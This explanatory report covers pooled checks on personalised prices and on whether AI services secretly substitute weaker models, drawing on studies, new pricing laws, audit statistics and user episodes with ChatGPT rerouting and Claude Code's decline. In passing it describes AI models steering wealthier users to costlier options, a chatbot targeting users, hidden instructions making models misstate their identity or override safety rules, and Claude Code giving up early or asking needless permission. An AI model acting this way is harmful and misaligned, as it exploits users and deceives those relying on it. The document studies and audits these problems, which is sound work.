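*Who is fiddling with prices?* (Iordanou, Soriente and colleagues, 2017) describes the Price Sheriff, the closest thing to a pool. About a thousand people let their browsers check prices for one another. The system used cryptography to protect their privacy and kept the checks from affecting the browsing history of the people whose browsers made them. Some retailers charged people in the same country different prices, and the researchers concluded that the cause was experiments, not personal data. Unlike a user agent, the Price Sheriff did not read its users' receipts or complaints.

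Fares for taxi-style rides are harder to compare than grocery prices because the market changes from minute to minute. For Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride*, 174 volunteers checked Uber and Lyft fares in March and April 2026. All 30 routes had at least two clusters of prices, and the median gap between the highest and lowest clusters was 50%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber, Lyft accused of charging different fees for the same rides* (2026). Two volunteers in Florida requested the same Uber ride within the same minute and saw fares of $94.96 and $65.95.

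Both companies disputed the findings. Uber said that it does not personalise fares and that the study ignored how far a driver had to travel to the pickup point. WSOC-TV's *Same ride, different price* reports that Lyft pointed to an "observer effect", in which dozens of people checking one route look like a surge in demand, which can raise the price. These objections are reasonable but may not explain everything. On one New York route, 17 volunteers saw fares around $47 and three saw fares below $40. That looks more like two groups than a market that changes every second, though it doesn't show what put people in one group or the other. Testing with identical accounts, as Hannak and colleagues did in their experiments, would show how much fares vary when the rider's details stay the same.

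### What agents would change

Nobody appears to have published a trial in which AI agents pool the prices they see, so their advantages can only be inferred. The most obvious is that agents would waste fewer records. The Instacart researchers lost 56% of their submissions, mostly to mistakes that software would rarely make. They also needed hundreds of people to spend about an hour each on a list of 20 items, while agents could check a similar list in minutes without their users present.

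A pool would need very few members to notice random price tests. At the Seattle Safeway, a box of Wheat Thins cost $4.89 for 62% of shoppers, $4.69 for 22%, $4.31 for 8%, and $3.99 for 8%. Two randomly chosen shoppers would have seen different prices 55% of the time, and a group of five would have found a difference 91% of the time. The pool would need far more members to find out whether a price depends on who the shopper is, because it would have to compare groups of shoppers.

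Agents could also keep checking prices every day to find out whether the same family always pays more, which would show how realistic the $1,200 estimate is. And they could record what people actually pay. The Instacart study collected basket prices but not taxes or service fees, and some discounts appear only to customers with the right membership or history. An agent that makes the purchase has a receipt that includes these charges and discounts. The same records would show whether an AI company offered some subscribers a cheaper renewal than others.

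Agents would also bring new problems, such as changing the prices they are trying to measure. If Lyft is right, a thousand agents checking the same route would push up its fare. A pool could avoid this by comparing trips that its members were taking anyway, but fewer of those trips would match exactly.

Sellers may also recognise agents. In *FP-Agent*, Wang (2026) recorded how seven AI browsing agents and human users typed, scrolled and moved the mouse while booking flights and shopping. Software trained on this behaviour detected all seven agents. A seller could therefore show agents one price and people another, although Wang did not test whether any seller does this.

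The agent itself may also cause a difference. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave 13 AI models access to invented users' profiles and emails and asked them to recommend flights, health insurance or graduate programmes. Every user made the same request and had the same 200 options at the same prices. Eight of the models systematically recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gaps, $198 for flights and $284 a month for insurance. Some models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users even when the user had asked for the cheapest one.

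If a pool compared only what its members paid, the data would show richer members paying more for flights, and the airline might be wrongly blamed. To avoid this mistake, agents would have to record every price the seller offered as well as the one they chose. Blocking the agents' access to financial information removed most of the gap in flight prices, but a pool needs some of that information to find out whether sellers target people by wealth.

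Agents that hide their users' identities may prevent personal pricing but also make it impossible to prove. *Private Again* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that shops from its own account, pays with a single-use card and sends the goods to a parcel locker. Like the buying groups described earlier, this would stop a seller from charging particular people more. But someone who suspects discrimination would have no similar customer to compare with, because the seller's records would contain only anonymous agents. A pool could provide some of the missing comparisons, since each agent has access to its own user's age or income even when the seller does not. This would matter most where the seller could still identify the buyer, which Mukherjee and Chang note could happen through device data, payment details or a shipping address.

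### From a finding to a consequence

Instacart ended its price tests 13 days after the investigation appeared. Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* gives the timeline. The findings came out on December 9, 2025, and a senator announced a bill against personalised prices the same day. Within two weeks at least 12 members of Congress had written to Instacart or to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. On December 17 Reuters reported that the FTC was investigating. Instacart's share price fell about 7% on that news, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog Celebrates Victory Over Instacart Pricing Scheme*. On December 22 the company said retailers could no longer test item prices on its platform.

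Retailers and brands can still test promotions there, so shoppers may see different discounts. The investigation had also found signs of this. Everyone at one Safeway saw ketchup for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59.

Bad publicity and the threat of an investigation seem to have been the main pressures on Instacart. The company said it was responding to customers' feedback, but neither account shows that customers left. In the earlier theory, L is the provider's loss from exposure, and the visible part of that loss here came from investors and officials. It also helped that Instacart admitted to the tests. Uber and Lyft could offer innocent explanations for their fares, and the volunteers had no way to rule those explanations out.

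However, customers can punish a seller quietly by buying less. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) cites a field experiment by Anderson and Simester on people who had recently bought something that the seller later discounted. Those who saw deeper discounts placed 14.8% fewer orders over the next 28 months, and the effect was largest among the firm's most valuable customers. These customers were comparing a new price with the one they had paid, but learning that a neighbour had paid less may well have a similar effect.

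The FTC can demand companies' internal records, but it has learned less than one might expect about individualised pricing. In January 2025 it reported that grocers, clothing companies and others were using outside firms to individualise online prices based on shoppers' locations, browsing histories and how long they left items in a virtual cart. The agency has since criticised that study for examining only the outside firms, and says it "learned nothing about actual pricing decisions", according to National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study*.

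On October 28, 2026, the FTC ordered nine companies to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay. The nine include Instacart, Uber and Lyft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others to share how they use personal* (2026). They have 45 days to answer, which makes the first replies due in mid-December at the earliest. Instacart, Delta and JetBlue have denied setting individual prices from personal data.

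### The new pricing laws

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act took effect in November 2025, before the Instacart findings came out. A company whose algorithm uses personal data to set a price must display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". The law survived a free-speech challenge, according to Mondaq's *New York Algorithmic Pricing Law Enacted As Other Jurisdictions Weigh Controls*, and each violation carries a penalty of up to $1,000. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, after first giving the company a chance to comply, according to Mondaq's *Dynamic Pricing In The Crosshairs*. In January 2026 the attorney general complained that Instacart had hidden its notices behind fine print.

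Groundwork points out that the notice doesn't tell shoppers which data the company used, or whether their price went up or down. A pool could help with the second question by showing members what other people paid.

Several places have gone further and restricted personalised prices themselves. *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) describes the situation in mid-November, and National Law Review's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* compares the state laws.

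| Place | Measure | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| New York State | Disclosure of personalised prices | In force since November 10, 2025 |
| New York State | Ban | Passed in June 2026; still unsigned on November 13 |
| New York City | Ban | Council approved it on November 12, 2026; awaiting the mayor |
| Seattle | Ban | Signed in October 2026 |
| Connecticut | Ban for retailers and delivery services; disclosure for many other online sellers | Starts July 1, 2027 |
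| Maryland, New Jersey | Restrictions on personalised prices | Enacted |
| United States | FTC policy requiring disclosure | Proposed in August 2026 |

New York's governor has until the end of 2026 to act on the state ban, according to IBTimes UK's *New York Just Banned Shops From Charging You More* (2026). The city's mayor supports the city ban, which will become law without a signature after 30 days unless the mayor vetoes it.

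Common Dreams' *New York City Fights 'Predatory Corporate Tactics' With Ban on Surveillance Pricing* reports that the New York City Council cited the 23% price gaps at "a major grocery delivery platform" when explaining the need for its ban. The ban covers prices based on personal data, but Instacart says its tests used none. The investigation therefore helped to justify a law that might not have prevented the price gaps it found. A pool would face the same risk, since people may remember the size of a gap and forget what the evidence showed about its cause.

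### The case for charging people different prices

Some economists defend personalised prices because they can make goods affordable to people with less money. Suppose a seller has 100 possible customers and negligible costs. Sixty would pay up to $20 and the other 40 up to $10. The most profitable single price is $20, which brings in $1,200, while $10 would bring in only $1,000. The 40 poorer customers therefore go without. If the seller could recognise them and offer them a price of $9, they would be better off and nobody else would pay more.

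The result changes if only 40 customers would pay $20. The best single price is then $10, and everyone buys. With personal prices, the seller can charge those 40 people up to $20 and has no reason to charge the others less than $10. The seller earns up to $400 more, and no customer is better off.

In real markets, personal prices can lower what most customers pay and still leave customers worse off overall. Xie cites a field experiment by Dubé and Misra, who estimated the effect of replacing the most profitable single price with personal ones. More than 60% of customers would pay less. But the total benefit to customers, the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they paid, would fall by 23%, because the minority who paid more would lose more than the majority gained. Expected profit would rise by 19%.

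Lee Hepner, a lawyer at the advocacy group American Economic Liberties Project, presented the critics' case to a US Senate subcommittee on August 4, 2026. In *Testimony of Lee A. Hepner* (2026), Hepner argued that price discrimination requires some market power, because customers would otherwise go to a competitor. When sellers have that power, lower prices are hard to find, because sellers are looking for the most each person will pay. That amount depends on more than wealth. Hepner's examples include travellers who must get to a funeral and new parents who need a thermometer quickly.

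Two legal cases in the testimony come close to selective exploitation. In 2015, customers of Farmers Insurance alleged that the company had raised premiums for people it judged less sensitive to price. The case was settled, so no court ruled on the allegation. Hepner also cites evidence from the FTC's case against Meta that the company showed more advertisements to users it thought less likely to leave. That difference is in advertising, not price, so a pool that compared only prices would miss it.

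Businesses reply that bans will destroy discounts people like. The New York State bill protects loyalty programmes customers choose to join, but requires companies to offer discounts "uniformly" to everyone eligible. The head of the state's grocery association said members would stop offering rewards because the wording is unclear, according to WXXI News' *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive* (2026). The attorney general's office disagrees and says most programmes could continue. But the bill would prohibit a discount meant to persuade someone to buy an item already in their cart.

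A pool could do the same kind of damage without any law. If it published only the size of a price gap, an embarrassed seller might close the gap by withdrawing the lower price, and the members who had relied on that price would pay more. The pool would therefore have to report who paid less as well as who paid more.

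## Testing whether an AI service is what it claims to be

The quality of an AI service, unlike its price, is not a single number, and a model working normally usually gives different answers to the same question. If two people ask an assistant to check the same lease, one answer may warn about the deposit and the other about the notice period. Answers can differ even when the random choice of words is switched off. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, compared commercial services in that mode with copies of the same two models on their own machines. The outputs never matched exactly across 100 questions, probably because the hardware and software differed.

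Researchers have therefore concentrated on the narrower question of whether a service runs the model it names. *Model substitution* means serving a different or weaker model than the one named or paid for. A provider can cut its costs by using a smaller model, an older one or a compressed copy, which stores each of the model's internal numbers in, say, 4 or 8 bits instead of 16. It can also substitute models for only a fraction of requests, which *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls "dilution".

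### Comparing samples of answers

The easiest test is to ask the model what it is. Cai and colleagues found that models can name their family but rarely their size, and that a hidden instruction to claim another identity usually worked. Exams are harder to fake but can miss a substitute with similar skills. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found signs that an unofficial reseller was answering requests for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download. The two models score similarly on graduate-level science questions (45% and 43%) but differ more on competition mathematics (14% and 3%).

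*Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares whole samples of answers. An agent sends the same prompts several times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model. Software then measures how similar the answers are, for instance by counting the positions at which two answers have the same word. If the models are the same, an answer from the service should resemble the copy's answers as much as it resembles the service's other answers. The test statistic is

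gap = similarity within the service's answers + similarity within the copy's answers − 2 × similarity between the two

If all three averages are 0.40, the gap is zero. If the average similarity between the two falls to 0.30, the gap is 0.20. A permutation test estimates how often chance would produce a gap that large.

Cai and colleagues tried this and other text-only methods on compressed models. With small models, the comparison of samples detected 8-bit compression less than 20% of the time, and often about 5%, the same as its false alarm rate. It did better with larger models, but not when only 20% of the answers came from the substitute. Software trained to recognise writing style did no better than chance at telling compressed models from the originals. They concluded that no software method available to ordinary users could reliably catch a determined provider.

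This is partly because mild compression changes a model so little. In the same study, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 78.2% on a general knowledge exam, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%. A customer who paid for the original has still received something else, but a pool with limited resources should probably look for bigger drops in quality first.

### The rank-based uniformity test

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a more sensitive test that sends each question to the service only once. The questions come from real conversations, so the provider has less chance of recognising a test and answering it with the genuine model. The procedure is:

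1. Send 100 ordinary questions to the service, once each, and keep up to 30 tokens of every answer. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)
2. Have a trusted copy of the model answer each question 100 times, which gives 10,000 answers for comparison.
3. Score every answer by how unusual its words are for the trusted copy. At each position the copy ranks all possible next tokens from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that actually appear.
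4. For each question, find where the service's score falls among the copy's 100 scores, as a fraction between 0 and 1.
5. Check whether the 100 fractions are spread evenly. If the service runs the same model, its answer is just one more draw from that model and is equally likely to land anywhere. A different model tends to choose words that the copy ranks lower, so its fractions bunch towards 1.

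To measure the unevenness, the software sorts the n fractions from smallest to largest and calculates

W = 1/(12n) + the sum over i of (rᵢ − (2i − 1)/(2n))²

where rᵢ is the i-th fraction. With four questions, perfectly even fractions would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Suppose an honest service gets 0.12, 0.35, 0.66 and 0.90. Then W is about 0.02. A substitute that gets 0.70, 0.81, 0.93 and 0.98 has a W of about 0.64. Chance produces a value above roughly 0.46 only 5% of the time, so the substitute fails.

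Zhu and colleagues measured how often the test detected a provider that used a substitute for some share of requests, then averaged the detection rate over all shares from 0% to 100%. A test that flagged services at random 5% of the time would score 5%.

| What the provider does | Average chance of detection |
|---|---|
| Adds a hidden prompt that overrides safety rules | 86–90% |
| Uses a 4-bit version | 39–64% |
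| Uses an 8-bit version | 5–13% |

The test also flagged two commercial hosts of a small Llama model in 96% and 99% of runs, compared with 9% for the same model on another graphics chip. It doesn't show what the hosts had changed, and the change may have been harmless. The test also needs a trusted copy of the model, so it works only on *open-weight* models, whose files anyone can download.

### Allowing for honest differences

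Honest hosts of the same model use different randomness settings, repetition penalties and default instructions. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) raised the threshold for accusing a provider to allow for these differences. At that threshold, its version of the rank test, using 200 requests, never caught a provider that sent 10% of requests to a related substitute model.

Their own method relies on the fact that an honest setting shifts all the answers a little, while occasional substitution produces a few very odd ones. The software gives each answer a score, z, which is the number of standard deviations by which its total surprise under the trusted copy exceeds the expected amount. It then adjusts the copy's randomness until the z scores balance around zero, which removes most of the effect of honest settings. Finally, it counts the answers that still have a z above 3. An accusation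 requires more than a set number of these out of 200 answers, and that number ranges from five to eight depending on the model and the length of the answers.

Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 apparently honest services, and the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. They also tested 16 combinations of substitute, model and answer length. When 10% of requests were substituted, the chance of detection was at least 69% in 13 of these combinations, and the median was 99%. A check of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents, not counting two to eight minutes of graphics processor time.

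The method does badly when the substitute is a closely related model. In one case, it caught a developer serving the previous release of the same model at most 7% of the time, even with 400 requests, a quarter of them answered by the substitute. It also flagged a host that openly adds its own instructions, in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. A pool that used the method would therefore have to check what a provider discloses before accusing it.

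### Tracking the probabilities behind the words

Before a model picks a word, it assigns a probability to every possible one. Some services return the probabilities of the top few, which carry far more information than the chosen word. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the letter "x", limits the reply to one token and records these probabilities. The probabilities vary between identical requests, so the software averages several responses and compares the average with an earlier one.

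Checking a model hourly with this method would cost about $0.14 a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, while comparing samples of text would cost $146. In laboratory tests, the method detected a single step of extra training. It compares the service with its own past behavior, so it needs no trusted copy of the model but can't show that the service ran the right model to begin with.

Chauvin and colleagues watched 189 services from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Two of the providers they contacted replied, and both declined to give details. The method can't distinguish a weaker model from new server software. It also requires services to return probabilities, and only 23% of those the team could reach through OpenRouter, a popular marketplace for models, did so.

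*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors an AI service using only the text of its answers. The system sends a fixed set of prompts at intervals and checks whether the distribution of answers has shifted. When several providers hosted the same model, some were noticeably more stable than others.

### What resellers deliver

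A *gateway* resells access to many developers' models through one account. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of tests called GateScope and applies it to ten commercial gateways. To check whether a gateway had substituted a different model for the one requested, the researchers asked each model 55 questions, five times each. Software trained on answers from the developers' own services then judged which model had written each reply, using features such as correctness, the number of reasoning steps and formatting.

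They tested memory with a 25-turn conversation. The tester gives the model an identity and a preference, changes the preference halfway through, talks about unrelated things and then asks for both. A gateway that secretly drops the early turns to save money will fail. The table gives results for OpenAI's own service and four of the ten gateways, which Lin and colleagues did not name:

| Service | "GPT-4o" answers recognised as GPT-4o | "GPT-5" answers recognised as GPT-5 | Memory still correct at turn 24 (GPT-4o) | GPT-4o overcharge |
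|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI directly | 98% | 97% | 5 of 5 | None |
| Gateway 1 | 93% | 97% | 5 of 5 | None |
| Gateway 2 | 62% | 48% | 1 of 5 | None |
| Gateway 3 | 47% | 13% | 4 of 5 | None |
| Gateway 4 | 90% | 92% | 3 of 5 | 63% |

The worst overcharging was at a gateway that mostly seemed to serve the right model, so a pool would have to test for each problem separately. The low recognition rates suggest substitution but don't prove it, because a gateway that added its own instructions could also change the answers. A pool would also need to compare memory failures with the developer's own service, which can fail too. When Lin and colleagues ran the conversation on the smaller GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI's own service passed at turn 24 in only one of five runs.

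Zhang and colleagues ran an identity check on 24 model services from three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed. In a trial on known models, the check wrongly flagged honest services 3% of the time, which would account for about one of the 11. Four of the 11 matched a larger or newer model than the one advertised, so a failed check doesn't always mean that customers got a worse model.

A service can pass the check and still not give users what they paid for. The check correctly identified Google's Gemini-2.5-flash at all three resellers, but the model answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly there, compared with 84% through Google. The cause may have been something other than the choice of model, such as the settings. A pool should therefore test answer quality as well as model identity.

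### Checking the bill

Developers and gateways usually charge businesses by the token, with a discount for *cached* input, meaning text that the service has recently processed. An agent can calculate what a request should cost:

cost = (input − cached input) × input price + cached input × cached price + output × output price

For GPT-4o, eight of the ten gateways charged exactly their published prices multiplied by the token counts they reported. The other two charged 7.6% and 62.8% too much. Because Lin and colleagues relied on those reported counts, a match shows only that the gateway multiplied correctly. One of the eight reported 82% more output tokens than OpenAI did for the same questions. Either a wordier model or an inflated count would explain this, and an agent that saved the answers could count the tokens itself to find out which.

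Seven gateways gave no discount for cached input, which the check did not treat as an error. Agents also can't count the tokens of a model's hidden reasoning, although customers often pay for them. A flat monthly subscription has no token bill to check, so a subscriber's agent could only record how much use the service allowed before cutting off access.

### Public trackers

Several websites rerun the same tests on popular models and publish the results. AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection & LLM degradation monitoring* describes a site that tests 25 models from six developers. It repeats coding tasks every four hours, and reasoning and tool-use tasks every day. It also runs two short tasks every hour to catch a sudden collapse in performance. When the site's operators inserted 22 artificial drops from 100 points to 50 into past results, the hourly test caught all of them, typically within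 four hours.

Slow declines take longer to confirm. For coding and reasoning, the site adds up how far each day's score falls below the running average, ignoring the first 0.01 each day, and raises an alarm when the total reaches 0.30. If scores run from 0 to 1, a lasting fall of 0.05 adds at most 0.04 a day, so it takes at least eight days to trigger the alarm. On November 8, 2026, none of the 25 models was below its recent baseline. The site also offers a service that steers customers' requests away from models with open alarms, so it has a commercial interest in people worrying about decline.

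Detecting a small decline takes many tests. MarginLab's tracker runs 50 programming tasks a day on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a single day's success rate must change by about 13.8 percentage points to be statistically significant. The threshold falls to 4.8 points over a week of 350 tasks and 2.3 points over 1,400 tasks. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* adds that even low false-alarm rates produce frequent alerts when monitoring is continuous. AI Stupid Level has 75 slow detectors, and if each had a 1% chance of a false alarm per day, the site would raise about five false alarms a week.

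These trackers can catch a broad loss of ability on tasks with checkable answers. They are less useful for detecting worse medical or financial advice, because software has no answer key to check it against.

### The same tests from many accounts

All of these tests check whether a service is wrong or has changed for everyone. They can miss a provider that treats some users differently, because a tracker measures only what its own accounts receive. Suppose a provider gives a weaker model to 2% of accounts. A tracker with a single account has a 98% chance of missing this, however many questions it sends. With 150 randomly chosen accounts, the chance that at least one is affected is 95%.

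A pool could split each test among its members' accounts. The rank test needs 100 answers, so 20 similar members could send five questions each. The test is most likely to detect a downgrade if the provider has downgraded everyone in that group, because every answer then comes from the weaker model. As in any other search for unequal treatment, the pool would have to find the right grouping and correct for the number of groupings it tried. The same approach could reveal *rerouting*, passing a user's request to another model because of the request's content or the account it came from.

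Nobody appears to have tried this. The nearest attempt is the earlier study of 800 people's own ChatGPT and Gemini accounts, which did not test for substituted models. Personalisation would complicate the tests, because services add information about the user to each request, and a test that reacts to a host's added instructions would probably react to this information too. Agents could make accounts comparable by switching off the service's memory, where the service allows it. The provider would still know whose account it was, but the test would miss any treatment that depended on the remembered details.

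Most of the popular assistants also run on closed models, which exist only on the computers of the developer and its partners. When testing a reseller, the developer's own service can act as the trusted copy. *KBF* (2026) reports a test of this kind that detected all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 controls. But when the developer is under suspicion, there is usually no independent copy to compare with. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that many auditing methods assume access that customers of hosted models don't have, and tries instead to identify a model from summaries of its reasoning.

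A pool can use its members' accounts as references for one another. If 980 accounts get similar answers and 20 get something different, the pool has found unequal treatment without needing a trusted copy of the model. This wouldn't show which group received the advertised model, though. If the developer moved everyone to a weaker model overnight, comparing new answers with older ones could reveal the change. Neither comparison would help if the model was weaker than advertised from the first day.

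### Proof from the provider

The main alternative is for providers to prove which model they run. Some processors contain a *trusted execution environment*, an isolated area that even the computer's operator can't secretly alter. In a process called *attestation*, the chip calculates a digital fingerprint of the software and model files loaded there and signs it with a key that only a genuine chip has. A user's agent checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one the developer published. If anyone has replaced or compressed the model, the fingerprints won't match.

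Cai and colleagues measured how much this method slowed an Nvidia H100 chip running a small Llama model. With 64 simultaneous requests, which resembles commercial use, the chip produced 2.9% fewer tokens per second, and the first token took 16% longer to arrive. They considered the method the most robust defence against substitution. Users would have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider, and the provider would have to take part. People outside the company would also need to be able to inspect the software around the model, or they could learn little from the fingerprint.

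Cryptography can provide similar proof without special chips. A *zero-knowledge proof* can show that an answer came from a particular model without revealing the model's contents. Chauvin and colleagues cite a system that takes several minutes to produce such a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model, which is too slow for a chat service. Faster methods exist, but they also need the provider's cooperation.

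Attestation would suit a pool because a developer can publish the fingerprint of a closed model without releasing the model. If every member's agent received the same fingerprint, the provider could not be giving some of them a weaker model, though it could still be giving them different instructions. In the earlier airline experiment, hidden instructions changed the advice without any change to the model. An attestation could also cover such instructions if the provider agreed to include them.

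Even that would not have exposed the earlier therapy chatbot, because all its simulated users talked to the same model, and the model itself chose which ones to target. To catch that kind of exploitation, agents have to compare the advice that different users receive.

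## What users have found by comparing notes on AI services

People already compare notes by hand, in forums and public bug reports, when an AI service seems to have changed. Five episodes between September 2025 and July 2026, three at OpenAI and two at Anthropic, give some idea of how much they can find out this way.

### Emotional messages in ChatGPT

In September 2025 many people who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT objected to the replies they were getting. OpenAI had started testing a router that sent some of their messages to other models. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained the router in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on September 28. He said the system might switch to GPT-5 or a reasoning model when a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics, to handle them with extra care. It switched one message at a time, and ChatGPT would say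 which model was active if the user asked.

Users had already identified one of the substitute models as "gpt-5-chat-safety", according to The Decoder, a technology news site. One user documented the switch, and others confirmed similar results. A technical review by someone called Lex found that harmless messages also triggered the switch if they were emotional, personal, or asked about the model's own persona or awareness. A second substitute seemed to answer prompts that might be asking for something illegal.

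OpenAI had described the router in a blog post earlier that month as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress". Users found that it applied much more broadly, and Turley's statement confirmed a wider scope. But ChatGPT still didn't notify users when it switched models, so they had to suspect a switch before they would think to ask. ChatGPT's answer isn't reliable either, because a hidden instruction can change it.

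Like the airline assistant in the earlier experiment, the router responds to signs of distress, though OpenAI says it does so to protect people. A list of the messages that triggered the switch can't show whether distressed users were better off. That would require comparing the advice they received with what GPT-4o would have told them, and neither Lex's review nor OpenAI's statement includes that comparison.

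### A model name in a log file

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its coding agent Codex, on February 5, 2026 (*GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, 2026). A week later, a subscriber who had been using it since the morning noticed that it had become slower and felt different. The subscriber turned on Codex's detailed logs and found that an older model, GPT-5.2, had produced a reply. The subscriber then posted the log line on the programmers' forum Hacker News and asked whether anyone else had seen the same thing (*Ask HN*, 2026).

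OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model the company treated as highly capable at cybersecurity tasks, so automated monitors looked for signs of suspicious activity and sent high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at such tasks. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic and acknowledged that the monitors would sometimes flag legitimate work.

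Some checks applied to whole accounts, whose owners could get the newer model back by verifying their identity. But one user said in a later comment in the *Ask HN* thread that they had verified and were rerouted again. In *Cannot use GPT-5.3-Codex on Codex Cloud*, a customer paying $2,400 a year objected to also having to supply a government ID and a selfie video. OpenAI said it planned to judge individual requests instead of accounts in most cases. It was also adding a notice to tell users when they were rerouted. At first only the newest test version of Codex's command-line program had the notice, and the other versions were to get it within days.

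The subscriber could tell which model had replied without statistics or other users' data. A user agent could read the same line after every request and report a switch immediately, as long as OpenAI's servers kept supplying the model's true name. Pooling logs would be more useful for finding out how many accounts OpenAI was rerouting and how many of those had done nothing suspicious, which a single log can't show.

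### The decline of Claude Code

The complaints about Claude Code took much longer to resolve. Users began reporting in early March 2026 that it had become less intelligent. By April 6 the argument centred on a report by Stella Laurenzo, AMD's director of AI. The report covered 6,852 of the company's session files, with 17,871 blocks of the model's reasoning and 234,760 tool calls (actions such as reading or editing a file).

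The data showed that Claude had at first studied code before changing it, but later began making changes first and reasoning less, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*. Laurenzo's team also ran a script to detect when Claude gave up early, dodged responsibility or asked for needless permission. The script found no cases in early March and about ten a day afterwards, according to TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*.

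Of the five episodes, this one came closest to the work of a user agent, because Claude wrote the report by analysing its own logs. A reader quoted the report's disclosure of this in the Hacker News discussion *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates*, where hundreds of others had upvoted the complaint. Several of them ran similar checks. One found 2.1 times as many swear words per message in their own recent sessions as in the three weeks before, and concluded that either the model or their own patience had degraded.

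Users disagreed about what had caused the decline. Some blamed a new option that let the model consider far more text at once, while others blamed a shortage of computing power, hidden sub-agents or the customers' own messy code. Several heavy users who split their work into small steps had seen no decline. Two people tried turning the reasoning effort up to its maximum and switching off a feature that let the model decide how long to think. One said this restored the old quality, but the other said the model was still reasoning at about a tenth of its former depth.

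Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied in the thread the same day and pointed to two settings changes. Since February 9, the new model Opus 4.6 had set the length of its own reasoning, and since early March the default effort had been medium, which the software had announced in a dialog box. He wrote that Anthropic had evaluated both changes carefully. He also wrote that Anthropic had stopped displaying the model's reasoning, but that this did not reduce the reasoning itself.

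Cherny's answer was incomplete. A bug had been damaging some sessions for 11 days by then, and Anthropic fixed it four days later. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, traced the complaints to three changes:

| Change | Active | Whom it affected | Why tests missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Users who kept the default | Tests showed only slightly lower intelligence |
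| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sessions that had been idle for over an hour | Two unrelated experiments hid it |
| Instruction to keep replies short | April 16 to April 20 | Claude Code users on three models | The first tests found no loss, but a later one found a 3% drop |

The bug came from an attempt to save time and money. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so that it can refer back to why it made earlier edits. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but the software cleared it again on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less memory of its reasons. Each of these requests also used more of the customer's allowance, which Anthropic believes explains separate complaints that usage limits were running out too fast.

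The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic had started investigating in early March, but at first it couldn't distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback, and neither its staff's own use nor its tests reproduced the problems.

Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems". The complaints were right that quality had declined, but less accurate about the causes. The table compares Anthropic's account with the claims in the report and in comments by noxa, a Hacker News user who claimed to have written the report.

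| Claim | How it held up |
|---|---|
| Claude Code had become worse | Confirmed. Two of the three changes were active on April 6 |
| Claude edited before studying the code, and gave up early | Plausible effects of those changes, though Anthropic did not report checking these measures |
| Reasoning had fallen by about 67% by late February | Unconfirmed. All three changes came later. Cherny said the February 9 change would have had some effect, and that hidden reasoning had probably distorted the figures |
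| Reasoning varied with the load on Anthropic's servers | Nothing in Anthropic's account supports this |
| Anthropic hid the reasoning so that nobody would notice | Cherny gave another reason, faster replies, and said users could turn the display back on |
| Subscribers got worse service than customers of the API, the direct connection for developers | Partly right. The API was unaffected, but Anthropic traced the faults to its products' software and not to a limit on subscriptions |

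Outsiders have only Anthropic's word for much of this, including its statement that it never intentionally degrades its models. The 67% figure came from Claude's analysis of stored transcripts, which by Cherny's account no longer contained the full reasoning. Any pool faces a similar risk, because an agent that assumes unrecorded behaviour never happened will report a decline that may not be real.

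Most users could not have checked the claims against their own past sessions. According to noxa, Claude Code deleted its logs after 20 days unless the user changed a setting, so people who hadn't changed the setting or saved copies had only their memories.

Public trackers would not have settled the matter either. One commenter noted that MarginLab's daily tests of Claude Code showed no problem. But an automated test that runs each task straight through never leaves a session idle for an hour, so it would not have triggered the bug. The instruction to keep replies short came later and lasted only four days, which is too little time for the tracker to detect a 3% drop.

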